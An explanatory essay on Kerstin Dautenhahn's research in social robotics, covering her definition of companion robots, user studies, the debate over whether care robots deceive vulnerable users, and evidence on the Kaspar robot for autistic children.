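# Kerstin Dautenhahn on the limits of robot companions and the ethics of care robots

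## Kerstin Dautenhahn's work and what she means by a companion robot

Kerstin Dautenhahn (born 1964) is a German researcher and one of the founders of social robotics, the branch of robotics that studies machines that interact directly with people, for example through speech and gesture. Most of her work is on robots for autistic children, including a child-sized humanoid named Kaspar, and robots that help people, especially older people, in their own homes. She has worked on "robot companions" since 2004, but she holds that robots are machines and should not take the place of human contact. She means less by "companion" than most people would.

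Dautenhahn came to robotics from biology. Her staff profile, the University of Waterloo's *Kerstin Dautenhahn, Dr. rer. nat*, lists a diploma in biology from Bielefeld University in 1990 and a doctorate in natural sciences in 1993. After research posts in Germany and Brussels and a lectureship at Reading, she moved in 2000 to the University of Hertfordshire, north of London. According to the University of Waterloo's *Professor, Canada 150 Research Chair in Intelligent Robotics*, she was a founder of the Adaptive Systems Research Group there and coordinated it until she left. Kaspar and the home robots date from her eighteen years at Hertfordshire.

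In August 2018 she took up a chair at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, where she founded and still directs the Social and Intelligent Robotics Research Laboratory. The university's *Prof. Kerstin Dautenhahn's Role in Canada's Robotics Research Highlighted* (2024) reports that unstable research funding in Britain after Brexit helped her decide to move. She now holds a Canada Research Chair in Socially Intelligent Robotics and remains a visiting professor at Hertfordshire.

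She is regarded as a founder partly because she started early and partly because she has worked to hold a young field together. In 2003 she and two roboticists based in the United States, Terrence Fong and Illah Nourbakhsh, published a survey of "socially interactive robots" that people still use for definitions. She edits the journal *Interaction Studies* and has been on the steering committee of RO-MAN, one of the field's main conferences, since 2006. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, made her a fellow in 2019 for contributions to social robotics and human-robot interaction.

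### Social robots, care robots, companions

In the broad sense, a social robot is one that uses social skills, such as speech, gesture or turn-taking, with people. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. A stricter early definition by Dautenhahn and Aude Billard, which appears in *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), describes a social robot as an embodied agent that belongs to a society of robots, humans or both, whose members can recognise one another, interact and learn from each other. A machine that greets visitors from a fixed script would not meet this definition. Current usage is looser. *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots* (2026) gives a general definition that covers any autonomous or semi-autonomous robot capable of socially meaningful behaviour and "affective interactions" with people.

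A care robot helps to look after people by doing physical tasks, giving reminders or providing company. The term applies to any robot that does this job, however it does it, so a machine that lifts patients out of bed is a care robot even if it doesn't speak. A talking museum guide is a social robot but not a care robot, because it doesn't look after anyone.

Dautenhahn's companion robot sits where the two overlap, though she does not define it by care. By her definition, a companion robot must be able to carry out "a range of useful tasks" and do so "in a socially acceptable manner". The definition goes back to *Socially intelligent robots* (Dautenhahn, 2007), and she repeated it in *Does anyone want to talk to me?* (Dautenhahn, Campbell and Syrdal, 2015), a paper on care homes.

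Dautenhahn's first condition, that a companion robot can do more than one useful task, is harder to meet than it looks. A robot vacuum cleaner is useful but has only one task. Sony's Aibo, a robot dog on sale in the early 2000s, would count as a companion in ordinary English, since its makers designed it to stir its owner's emotions. It probably does not meet Dautenhahn's definition, because even if entertainment is a useful task, it is only one.

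The second condition is about manners. In her 2007 paper, Dautenhahn used the word "robotiquette" for the social rules that would make a robot's behaviour comfortable and acceptable to the people around it. These rules cover everyday matters such as how fast the robot should approach, how close it should come, whether it should give way in a corridor, and whether it should offer help or wait to be asked.

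Neither condition requires friendship or affection. Accordingly, Adeline Chanseau, a Hertfordshire co-author of Dautenhahn's, wrote in The Conversation's *Robot companions are coming into our homes* (2016) that a robot companion's "first goal is to assist humans". The definition does not rule out friendship, however. Dautenhahn, Campbell and Syrdal noted that the role usually involves repeated contact over a long time, and they left open whether people would form human-like relationships with such machines.

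Her earlier writing was warmer. In *Robots We Like to Live With?!*, Dautenhahn (2004) used the dog as her model for a robot companion. She pointed out that dogs cannot read or play chess, yet they make lifelong companions because they give company and emotional support and do jobs such as guarding a house or guiding a blind person. As a biologist, she was interested in how a puppy becomes fit to live with. Its capacity for social learning is greatest in a critical period that ends at about sixteen weeks, and a livestock-guarding dog that spends those weeks among sheep will treat sheep as its companions for life.

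She proposed something similar for robots, in three phases. Researchers would first find out through user studies which behaviours and appearances people like. "Robot trainers" would then form a robot's basic personality in the laboratory, so that buyers could choose among "breeds". Last, the robot would adapt to the particular household. (She doubted that anyone would put as much time into socialising a robot as into raising a dog, which is why the trainers come in.)

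The stated purpose of all this was to meet people's "social, emotional and cognitive needs", and Dautenhahn left it open whether robots would turn out to be machines, assistants, companions "or even friends". This goes beyond doing useful work and behaving politely. The same 2004 paper contains a warning that anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts, feelings or character to something that is not human, might raise expectations of a robot's abilities that the robot could not fulfil. Still, the paper is evidence that she did not always exclude emotional needs from a robot's role. Her definition three years later did not include them. She may have changed her mind, or she may only have wanted a definition that engineers could test.

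### What 28 people wanted in 2005

In *What is a Robot Companion*, Dautenhahn, Woods and colleagues (2005) report a study of 28 potential users, all adult students or staff at the University of Hertfordshire. Half were women, and half of the group had a background in technology. Participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves and their experience of robots, then took part in live trials in a simulated living room with a PeopleBot, a human-sized robot that looked plainly mechanical. They then filled in a second questionnaire about what a future robot companion in the home should be and do.

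When asked about the robot's role, 79% of participants wanted an assistant, 71% a machine or appliance, and 46% a servant. Fewer than 18% wanted a friend, and fewer than 18% wanted a "mate". Participants answered yes or no to each role, so the shares overlap. Vacuuming was a task 96.4% wanted the robot to do, while only 10.7% wanted it to look after their children. The shares for guarding the house, entertainment and gardening fell in between.

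The answers about manners fit the later definition closely. Every participant wanted the robot to be considerate, 90% wanted it to be predictable, and 71% wanted to be able to control it. They split almost evenly on whether it should try to find out if they needed help (37%) or wait quietly (41%). While 71% wanted it to communicate like a human, only 36% wanted it to behave like one and 29% wanted it to look like one. These people had in mind something like a good butler, and Dautenhahn and colleagues suggested that roboticists study how butlers train, since a butler has to know when to speak and when to stand back.

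With only 28 people in the sample, each person counts for 3.6 percentage points, so the decimals are meaningless: 96.4% is 27 people and 10.7% is three. If the 28 had been drawn at random from the public, a standard 95% interval would put the share wanting a robot as an assistant between about 60% and 90%, and the share wanting one as a friend at no more than about 36%. The gap between the two is therefore too wide to be due to chance, but finer comparisons are not safe. The team also found that younger participants were more open to a robot friend than older ones. At most five people in the sample wanted a friend, so I would not rely on that finding.

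The participants were volunteers from one university, nobody was over 55, and the team did not record cultural background. Dautenhahn and her colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that the study took place in a simulated living room rather than a real home and that people had to imagine a product that did not exist. The age limit matters most, because most companion-robot projects are meant for older people. The team cites an earlier study by Massimiliano Scopelliti and others, which found that older people were more frightened than young people of having a robot at home.

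The paper's abstract and results also differ. According to the abstract, "a large proportion" of participants favoured a robot companion, but in the results just under 40%, or about 11 people, liked the idea, compared with 82% who liked having computer technology at home. The team attributed this to participants being familiar with computers but not robots, and noted that most seemed to enjoy the trials. The familiarity explanation could be right, but the study had no way to test it.

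The 2005 results come from a small group of academics and students who had met a robot only briefly. They thought they would want a polite machine that helped with the housework. They had not lived with a robot, so the results do not show how living with one affects a person.

### Out of the laboratory

The study was part of COGNIRON, "The Cognitive Robot Companion", a European Commission-funded project that ran from January 2004 to February 2008, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *The cognitive robot companion*. COGNIRON was one of Europe's first projects on robot companions for the home. Its official objective, on the European Union's research project database CORDIS, was a robot that would serve people as a companion in daily life. The CORDIS entry uses much more romantic language than Dautenhahn's definition, describing the robot as an "artificial creature" that will "mature to a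 true companion".

Two further European projects followed at Hertfordshire. LIREC worked on home robots that could run without a human operator, with an emphasis on social assistance. ACCOMPANY, which Hertfordshire coordinated from October 2011 to September 2014, had a budget of €4.8 million, of which the EU paid about €3.7 million, according to CORDIS's *Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years*. It aimed to help older people keep living independently at home. Users could teach the robot new routines themselves, and the partners ran long-term studies with older users and their carers in Britain, the Netherlands and France. The project also committed to writing ethical guidelines for service robots for older people.

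In the abstract of her Heriot-Watt University talk, *Robot Companions as Home Assistants and Therapeutic Tools*, Dautenhahn mentions practical jobs for the robot, such as fetching and carrying, and serving as a "cognitive prosthetic", or memory aid.

In 2015, Dautenhahn and colleagues named two lessons from this work. One was to move from the laboratory to a realistic home, and so the university acquired the Robot House. *In Good Company?* (Lehmann, Saez-Pons and colleagues, including Dautenhahn, 2015) describes it as looking like an ordinary, fully furnished British suburban house. A network of sensors tracks what the occupants are doing and sends this information to the robots. The house also lets researchers bring the same people back many times. In *Sharing spaces, sharing lives*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues followed eight people over six weeks. Eight is a very small sample, but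 repeated visits can show how people respond once a robot is no longer new to them, which a single session cannot.

The other lesson was to give up "Wizard-of-Oz" studies, in which a hidden person controls the robot while the participant believes it is acting on its own. The method is popular because it lets researchers test reactions to abilities that no robot yet has. But participants are responding partly to the operator's social skill, so the findings may not apply to a household robot, which will have no operator.

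The group did not always follow the first lesson strictly. For *In Good Company?*, Lehmann and colleagues used the Robot House as a film set. They recorded an actor arranging plastic flowers while Care-O-bot 3, a service robot with no face and no distinct head, stood by, and 119 people watched the videos online. In one video the robot turned its torso to follow the actor's movements, in another it turned the opposite way, and in the third it stayed still. Viewers took a few well-timed turns of the torso for engagement, rating the robot's likeability at 3.47 on a five-point scale when it followed the actor, 2.56 when it turned the opposite way and 2.20 when it stayed still.

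Lehmann and colleagues ran the experiment because a companion robot, as Dautenhahn defines it, is there to do tasks, but most of the day there is no task. They asked whether it should then go back to its charging station or stay near its user and "keep company", much as a pet does. The question is hard to avoid once a robot is kept in someone's house, and Dautenhahn's definition, based on useful work and good manners, does not answer it.

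Dautenhahn and the critics of companion robots disagree on three questions. The first is whether a robot that talks, nods or seems to pay attention deceives people into believing that it is alive, feels or cares. The second is whether a vulnerable child should form an emotional bond with a machine that cannot return it. The third is whether it is acceptable at all for a robot to keep an older person company when that person might otherwise have had, or been owed, human company.

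## Why she says robots are machines, and the dispute over deception

Dautenhahn accepts that people treat robots as if they were alive. In an interview for the University of Waterloo's *Is a robot a social being?*, she says that people give robots names and call them "he" or "she", and that some feel sorry for a humanoid robot when it falls over. The more a robot resembles a person, the more people do this.

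How people treat robots "does not change the nature of what they are", Dautenhahn said. "They are machines." She said any robot has more in common with her smartphone or her toaster than with a human being. Problems arise when people forget this. A humanlike robot disappoints its user by raising expectations it fails to meet, whereas people expect less of something that looks mechanical, such as a Roomba vacuum cleaner. She therefore builds robots that do not look perfectly human, such as Kaspar, which has a simplified face. According to her interviewer's paraphrase, she also leaves their mechanical parts exposed to keep the encounter "grounded in reality".

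Dautenhahn's claim that robots are machines and her advice on how to build them have different justifications. The risk of disappointing people is a good reason not to give a robot a human likeness it can't live up to, but it doesn't justify exposing the joints of a robot that never disappoints anyone. Her critics worry most about this second kind of robot.

In 2003 Dautenhahn was more cautious about the nature of robots. In *Roles and functions of robots in human society*, she warned that when she wrote of a "social relationship" with a robot, or of "attachment" to one, she was describing the user's side, not crediting the robot with social or emotional capacities like a person's. A relationship with a car, she wrote, "only exists in the mind of the human". People have always grown fond of objects, and she expected them to grow fond of robots far simpler than any animal. But she did not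 try to settle whether a robot could be genuinely social or could only mimic social behaviour.

Four years later she was firmer. "Robots are not sentient creatures," she told the social anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who quoted her in the Times Higher Education article *My friend the robot* (Richardson, 2007). She said she also had a "relationship" with her car, but that it was not like one with a human. In the same article she defended giving robots some human features, saying they were there "mainly as an interface" because people like to know where to look and speak when they talk to a machine.

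That is a sensible reason to give a robot a face, but users will not treat the face only as an interface, even if the designer meant it that way. In her 2003 paper, Dautenhahn described anthropomorphism as a habit people apply to almost anything, whether it is "a computer, a beetle, a rat, a human being, or a robot".

### The people who deploy robots

Dautenhahn told the University of Waterloo that she does not distrust robots. She worries about whether we can trust the people who deploy them.

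In 2003 she had argued that social robots are persuasive technologies, meaning systems designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour in a predetermined way. Her own robot for autistic children was one, since it was meant to change how the children interacted. But she warned that the same influence could serve "purely commercial or other manipulative purposes", and compared such a robot to a sales assistant who talks customers into buying things they don't need.

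This worry limits what her design advice can achieve. Whether a robot's behaviour is therapy or manipulation depends on the aims of whoever programs it, and a user cannot see those aims by looking at its motors. Richardson gives the related example of a British television advertisement in which Honda's humanoid robot Asimo walked unaided, although it was remote-controlled and needed a team of skilled researchers to make it work. Viewers could easily have got a false idea of what Asimo could do by itself, even though nobody would have mistaken it for a living thing.

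### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 Dautenhahn took part in a robotics retreat organised by two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences (the EPSRC) and one for the arts and humanities. The participants drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The rules appeared online in 2011 and later in a journal, as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). Dautenhahn is one of the paper's 14 authors.

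The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, another of the 14, recalls the drafting in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016). Nobody had required the group to produce a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. They settled the text by consensus, so it is better evidence of what Dautenhahn was willing to sign than of what she would have written alone.

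Much of it matches what she has said elsewhere. Robots are tools, and legal and moral responsibility for what they do always lies with humans. Under the fourth principle, which deals with deception, robots are manufactured artefacts that "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and designers must make it transparent that a robot is a machine. A version for the general public reads: "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users."

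The public version omits the requirement of transparency and leaves room for illusions that exploit nobody. Boden and colleagues confirm in their commentary that they meant to allow such illusions. They list "a form of companionship" for people who cannot keep pets as one of the great promises of robotics, and they think it is acceptable, sometimes even desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence. In their example of exploitation, an owner grows attached to a robot toy, and the manufacturer then claims that the toy has needs or desires that cost the family more money.

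This group takes transparency to mean that people must be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot is. They suggest a bar code on the robot or a register where an owner could look up its functions. They admit that this rule was the hardest to phrase and that putting it into practice would need more thought.

The exposed mechanics Dautenhahn favors show at a glance that a robot is a machine, without anyone having to consult a register, which matters for a child or a confused adult. But a register could record what the manufacturer built the robot to do, and by her own account of persuasive robots, users most need to know that.

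### Does a robot pet comfort only by deceiving?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case that robot pets depend on deception. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), he argued against giving them to lonely older people, using Sony's Aibo as his main example.

Sparrow accepts that real pets do people good. Part of the benefit comes from meeting other people at the vet or on walks, but much of it comes from the animal itself, which has experiences of its own and can be glad to see its owner. A robot only imitates this, so owners can get a pet's comfort from it only if they "systematically delude themselves", taking its frolicking for real happiness and its sulking for real sadness.

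Sparrow grants that owners know what they bought. But he thinks people who sincerely love a robot dog as they would a real dog, and not as they might love a car, must unconsciously hold a false belief about it. He considers this a minor failing in the owner, since the duty to see the world accurately is a weak one. He sees the serious wrong as that of designers and sellers who intend the delusion, and he also blames those who merely foresee it.

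He also argues that the owner's happiness doesn't settle the matter. In his example, a family connects their bedridden grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are going to dances and skiing downhill. The grandparents would be delighted, yet few people would think this an acceptable way to treat them.

Making a robot's machinery visible does little to answer this argument. Sparrow notes that hardly anyone could mistake Aibo for a living animal, given its plastic body and the way it walks. He is concerned with a delusion that persists even when owners know the facts, so showing them more of the facts will not end it. Some of the false information also came from marketing. Sparrow quotes promotional material that called Aibo "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and a visibly plastic body could not correct that claim.

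Dautenhahn's definition of a companion robot answers the charge of deception better than her design advice does. If a robot fetches a glass of water, its owner has the water whatever they believe about the robot. Sparrow doesn't object to robots as entertainment either, and treats them as equivalent to a television or a spinning top. His argument applies where the robot's value lies in its company.

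The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that owners hold a hidden belief. He infers the belief from the owner's feeling alone, so it is hard to see what an owner could say or do that would count as evidence against it.

### Whether deception needs a deceiver

Sparrow blames people for delusions they foresaw but did not intend, so it matters whether an unintended false belief counts as deception. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that it does. They focus on the person who is deceived, regardless of what the designer intended. They also propose legislation and a framework for assessing sensitive uses of robots.

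Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, take the opposite view, that deception requires intention. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, summarise their position as saying that a robot is deceptive only if its design explicitly misleads people into believing that it is a real human or animal. Tom Sorell helped to draft the Principles, but he and Heather Draper found difficulties in interpreting three of the five, some of them because care robots may also be meant to let users live by their own choices.

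If Sorell and Draper are right, visible machinery is a strong defence against the charge of deception, because a designer who leaves the motors showing is hardly trying to pass the robot off as an animal. On the Sharkeys' view, the motors help only if they change what users believe. The fourth principle bans deceptive design "to exploit" people, so it leans towards defining deception by intention. That seems fair for assigning blame, but the Sharkeys' definition is more useful for deciding what to put in a care home, because a resident who takes a robot for a baby is equally mistaken whatever its maker intended.

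### Prescott's objection

Tony Prescott, of the University of Sheffield, thinks the Principles go wrong in the other direction. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, argues that they assume people will see a robot as a tool so long as nothing disguises it. (He declares an interest, as a director of a company that develops companion and assistive robots.)

People may attribute motives to a robot even when its wiring is on show. Prescott cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animation of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as characters. Dautenhahn had conceded most of this point in her 2003 remark about beetles and rats. She can still claim that a mechanical look weakens the effect, but experiments would have to test that.

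Prescott, however, does not regard the effect as a mistake. People get caught up in the Heider and Simmel film, as they would in a play, while knowing that they are looking at shapes. He argues that someone can likewise have a real and meaningful emotional response to a robot without believing that it has feelings like a human's. This is a better answer to Sparrow than leaving a robot's mechanics exposed, because Prescott denies that affection requires a hidden false belief.

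He also rejects the machine argument, at least as a claim about all robots. He agrees that most present robots are little more than tools, but argues that it does not follow that every future robot must be. Scientists still dispute what emotion and intelligence are in humans, so he sees no reason to rule out in advance that a machine could have them. Sparrow similarly concedes that his objections would lapse if someone built a robot with a real personality. Visible machinery has no bearing on this, because it shows only what a robot is made of, and the dispute is over whether something made of motors could ever feel.

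### Pepper in two retirement villages

Philosophers have made most of these claims about users without testing them. Anouk van Maris, Alan Winfield (a co-author of the Principles) and their colleagues took the humanoid robot Pepper to two retirement villages in 2020 or earlier for *Designing Ethical Social Robots*. They recruited 17 residents and analysed results from 14, aged 61 to 90. Each had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which Pepper talked about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. A hidden experimenter prompted the robot to continue.

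Ten of the 14 people met two versions of Pepper. It spoke neutrally in four sessions and acted out emotions in the other four, using a higher, faster voice and larger gestures for happiness, and a lower, slower voice and smaller gestures for sadness. The remaining four people met only the neutral version.

The acted emotions made no significant difference to how the ten rated the robot or how attached they were to it. Average attachment was low to medium and did not grow over the four weeks, though two people scored high from the first measurement onwards. The ten saw the robot as more of a social presence than did the four who only met the neutral Pepper (p = 0.046). But van Maris and colleagues compared 13 such ratings. If the ratings were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about half the time.

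In the closing interviews, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had used it. Three people said yes, and all three found it acceptable because otherwise the robot would have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others said they did not feel deceived because they knew it was a machine.

Both of the highly attached participants were among the three who called Pepper deceptive, so they had grown fond of the robot even though they recognised its behaviour as an act. Prescott could describe this as a suspension of disbelief, while Sparrow could argue that they consciously knew what Pepper was but were still unconsciously mistaken about it. The interviews do not provide enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

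The lack of a difference between the two Peppers is weak evidence too. With ten people, the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, and the researchers deliberately kept the emotions mild. Pepper's body was the same throughout, so the study did not test exposed mechanics. The participants were also not the vulnerable users the fourth principle refers to. They lived independently, and the team excluded two residents with low scores on a cognitive test.

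### People with dementia

Wang and colleagues reviewed research on the people the fourth principle most concerns. They gathered 26 studies in which a total of 558 people with dementia met social robots of 21 different models, and examined how the participants understood the robots.

Many people moved back and forth between seeing the robot as alive and seeing it as a machine. One patient told Paro, a robot seal, that he loved it, then pointed out its batteries and added, "He's not dead yet." Carers in another study said that most residents knew a robot pet was not a real animal, but often saw it differently when it moved. Other participants seem to have mistaken the robot for a living being. A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its nappy. Some people became distressed when a robot cat meowed and they could not work out what it wanted.

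Sparrow's argument is stronger in these cases than it is for a healthy owner, because nobody has to infer an unconscious belief when a woman checks a robot's nappy. The cases also weaken the argument for making a robot's machinery visible, because people took signs that should have revealed a machine as signs of a sick or injured animal. When one robot cat felt hard to the touch, people thought it was injured, and when a robot stopped responding, someone called it dead.

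Wang and colleagues still suggest that machine-like features could serve as an ethical safeguard by breaking the illusion that a robot is alive. This is close to Dautenhahn's advice, but it is still a proposal. They conclude that existing studies cannot show which features of a robot cause deception, and they call for experiments that vary one feature at a time. Most of the evidence also comes from observations by researchers and carers, with little testimony from people with dementia about what they believed.

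Wang and colleagues argue that a resident who knowingly plays along with a robot cat is not deceived in a way that should trouble anyone. They object when a resident has a quick impression that the cat is alive and slower reflection, which dementia can impair, does not correct it. Even then, they would allow the robot if the therapeutic benefit greatly exceeded the ethical risk, but they leave open who should decide.

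The review better supports Dautenhahn's worry about the people who deploy robots. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff introduced the robot. In four, they introduced it clearly as a robot, in two they left its nature vague, and in one the staff and an experimenter treated it like a human baby. Thirteen studies reported what staff told residents during the sessions, and in five of these, staff kept up the illusion, for example by telling a patient that the robot liked him. Making the seal look plainly mechanical would not have stopped staff from saying such things.

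### When the robot can hold a conversation

Dautenhahn's 2003 paper and the Principles predate social robots that can converse freely. Many robots now do so through large language models, and their speech can mislead in ways that their appearance does not. The Waterloo interview includes the Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker with a voice assistant, as an example of a device from which people expect little, but the example holds only if the device converses poorly. Her point about expectations applies as much to fluent speech as to a lifelike face.

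*See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk between people and a robot that ran on a language model, gives examples of this. One participant mentioned some misplaced holiday photographs and afterwards praised "the empathy that it showed". Another felt guilty about ending a ten-turn conversation because the robot kept asking questions. When someone asked whether it was the robot they walked past in another building, it replied, "Yes, that's likely me."

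A user can see every cable on such a robot and still take its words as sympathy. The researchers recommend treating these studies as possible deception, getting approval from an ethics board, and warning participants beforehand or at least debriefing them properly afterwards. None of the 26 dementia studies reported a debriefing.

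## Autistic children: attachment to a robot as a means to human contact

A child can know that a robot is a machine and still grow attached to it. Whether that is good matters most for autistic children, the group Dautenhahn has worked with longest. Autism is a lifelong developmental condition. Autistic people's abilities vary enormously, but they generally find social interaction and communication difficult and often have narrow interests or repetitive habits. A robot that an autistic child likes could lead the child towards other people or give the child another reason to avoid them.

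Dautenhahn's Aurora project, which began in 1998, studied whether robots could help autistic children practise basic social skills. Teachers often taught these skills in tightly structured sessions, repeatedly prompting a child to make eye contact or take turns. The children in Aurora were 8 to 12 years old, and some did not speak. They could do as they liked, whether that meant chasing the small wheeled robot, lying on the floor beside it or watching it from a distance. Adults stepped in only if a child was about to damage the robot or had switched it off.

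### Playmate, mediator, actor

In her 2003 paper on Aurora, Dautenhahn described three roles for a robot, and her view of attachment changes with the role.

A "therapeutic playmate" plays with one child at a time while a teacher and the experimenters look on. It has to hold the child's attention for at least four to ten minutes so that the child can practise skills such as turn-taking. Dautenhahn argued that some attachment helps because an interested child plays for longer and is therefore more likely to benefit. But she added that "the robot should of course not become a substitute for human beings".

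A robot acting as a "social mediator" encourages children to interact with each other and with adults. If it succeeds, the child no longer needs it, and Dautenhahn says the robot would "disappear". Strong attachment to the robot could therefore be "counterproductive".

Robots as "model social actors" would act out social situations, behaving more simply and predictably than human actors, and gradually draw the child into the performance. This was only a proposal in 2003. Dautenhahn did not discuss attachment in this role, and a child hardly needs to be attached to a robot to watch it perform.

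She put "attachment" in inverted commas, and seems to have meant little more than lasting interest when she used it of the playmate. Even so, one robot may have to be a playmate first and a mediator later, so the child must like it enough to keep playing and then be willing to give it up. The paper does not specify how much attachment is too much, or how a teacher would recognise it.

Her group returned to the danger two years later in *Robots as Isolators or Mediators for Children with Autism A Cautionary Tale* (2005). Robins, Dautenhahn and Dubowski gave examples from their own trials of children behaving in isolated and repetitive ways around robots. They warned of relationships with a "social" robot that "would isolate the children from other humans even further". The paper appeared five years before the best-known outside critics published their case.

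### What the early trials found

Aurora had gone through three phases by 2003. The first, with five children, showed that the robot was safe, that the children were not afraid of it, and that they would play with it for ten minutes or more. They preferred a robot that reacted to them to one that rigidly repeated itself.

In the second phase, 18 children played with the robot and with a toy truck that did not respond to them. Most paid more attention to the robot and engaged with it more. This showed that the robot was interesting, but not that the children learned anything from it.

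The third phase came closest to testing the mediator role. Teachers matched three pairs of children by ability and by how well they knew each other, and each pair played with the robot. Werry, Dautenhahn and colleagues first reported these trials in *Can Social Interaction Skills Be Taught by a Social Agent?* In the most socially able pair, an experimenter showed one child how to chase the robot, and that child taught the other. The middle pair played at the same time but not with each other, and one of them was more interested in the car park outside. The least able pair fought over the robot, and one child told the other to "leave him alone".

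Each pair played much as they did outside the trial. Dautenhahn took this as a good sign because it meant the setting was not artificial. But it also means the robot did not obviously change how the children got on. The trials had no comparison toy, so it is unclear whether a football would have worked as well. She wrote that the trials showed a robot could mediate play, and left later studies to test whether it could improve children's social skills.

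### Kaspar

The group built Kaspar in 2005, originally around a shop-window dummy of a two-year-old. It has eyes, a nose and a mouth that can form simple expressions, but no facial hair or skin colouring. Dautenhahn, Nehaniv and colleagues (2009), in *KASPAR*, say they wanted a face that people could interpret in different ways, with a few clear human cues whose effects they could study individually. They contrast it with Kismet, an American robot head whose babyish features led people to treat it like an infant. They did not make cuteness a priority for Kaspar because they did not want people to act as its caretakers. This was probably wise, since children are supposed to outgrow the robot.

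Dautenhahn also values predictability. Autistic children are comfortable with computers, she said in an article quoted by the University of Hertfordshire (2016), and robots are like computers "but with a physical presence". Kaspar's smile is the same every time, unlike a person's, which can mean many things. However, the first Aurora children grew less interested when the robot merely repeated itself.

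Her main safeguard against isolation is that when Kaspar plays with a child, "there is always somebody else present", as she said in the University of Hertfordshire's *Kaspar on Today Programme*. That person may be a teacher, a parent or another child. The aim is for the autistic child to interact with them through the robot.

An adult usually controls Kaspar as well. *Developing Kaspar* (Wood, Zaraki and colleagues, 2019), which Dautenhahn co-wrote, gives practical and ethical reasons for this. A robot that misread a child could upset the child or encourage the wrong behaviour. An earlier version that ran by itself was also too inflexible for children with greater difficulties. In the newer system, the software suggests Kaspar's next action and an adult approves or overrides it. The designers hid the wires and motors to protect children's fingers, but gave the neck a transparent cover so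 that children could still see that Kaspar was a robot.

One common exercise fits poorly with that openness. If a child hits Kaspar, the robot turns away, covers its eyes and says that it hurts. The adult then asks the child how Kaspar feels and how to make it happy again. This lets the child practise responding to someone they have hurt without putting another child at risk, but it relies on the robot saying it is in pain when it cannot feel any.

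### Nineteen children in a nursery

Dautenhahn's group later gave Kaspar to a Hertfordshire nursery for autistic children aged 2 to 6, to see how staff would use it with no researcher in the room. Nineteen children took part for an average of 16.5 months and had about 27 sessions each. Staff rated every child at the beginning and end on 123 items covering five areas of development.

No child's scores fell in any area. Children who had more sessions improved more in sensory development (r = 0.54) and communication (r = 0.48). But once the researchers allowed for how long each child had been in the study, only the sensory result remained statistically significant. The correlation with number of sessions was weakest for social and emotional development (r = 0.21, p = 0.40), the area closest to Dautenhahn's purpose.

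The study had no comparison group, and children of this age develop quickly anyway. The nursery staff also rated the children, and they may have given more sessions to those who were already doing well. The researchers acknowledged these problems and did not claim that Kaspar caused the improvement.

The staff's accounts are more encouraging. They described children who learned phrases with Kaspar and then used them in other situations. The University of Hertfordshire quotes the head teacher recalling a boy who used to hit other children and seemed to learn through Kaspar that hitting makes people sad. But staff found such changes hard to measure. Some children also hit Kaspar more often to hear it tell them off, because its lines for that were more elaborate than its praise.

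Some children also took over the keypad that controlled Kaspar and played with the robot alone, ignoring the adult. Robins and colleagues had warned about this isolation. It happened with an adult in the room, so her rule is not enough by itself. The staff responded by having the children use picture cards to ask for a game, which brought the adult back into the exchange.

### Whether the skills carry over to people

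Dautenhahn's case for allowing some attachment depends on children using what they practise with a robot when they are with people. Researchers tested this fairly directly with one of Kaspar's earlier games. Pairs of autistic children played a cooperative game with the robot over a long period, and the researchers watched each pair play without Kaspar before and afterwards. Wood and colleagues report that the children cooperated better by the end, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the robot's effect from that of practising the game.

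A randomised trial could test whether Kaspar works. In *Feasibility study of a randomised controlled trial*, Mengoni, Irvine and colleagues (2017), including Dautenhahn, published a plan for a small preliminary trial of the robot. That trial has since finished, but a feasibility study is meant to test whether a full trial is practical, not whether the robot works.

The best recent evidence comes from other robots. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, combined five randomised trials of social and communication skills, with 151 autistic children. The average effect favoured the robots by 0.45 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the true average could range from a moderate harm to a very large benefit. The two trials with the clearest gains counted particular behaviours, such as gestures, while a trial that used a general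 rating of autistic traits found no significant difference between the groups. Children may learn the skill they practise without changing much in other ways, but five small trials are not enough to establish that.

A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, describes two recent randomised trials as the strongest evidence for robot-assisted therapy. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 clinic sessions on joint attention, imitation and turn-taking. The children who had robot-assisted therapy were more engaged than those who had ordinary therapy, but the two groups' results were equivalent. The second trial also found equivalent results, after five sessions with a simpler, portable set-up.

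That is a respectable result for the robots, but it does not fit easily with Dautenhahn's argument about the playmate. She expected children who were more interested to benefit more, and these children were more interested but did not learn more. However, she reasoned that interested children would play for longer, and a fixed number of sessions gives them little chance to do so.

In another trial, Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) compared a robot dog with a real one. They studied 65 children with autism or Down syndrome, who had five sessions with a therapy dog, five similar sessions with a responsive robot dog, or neither. Parents filled in questionnaires about their children. According to *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, the real dog produced greater gains in emotional attunement and regulation than the robot or no treatment,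 although a few children responded strongly to the robot. Parents presumably knew which kind of dog their child had met, which could have influenced their answers.

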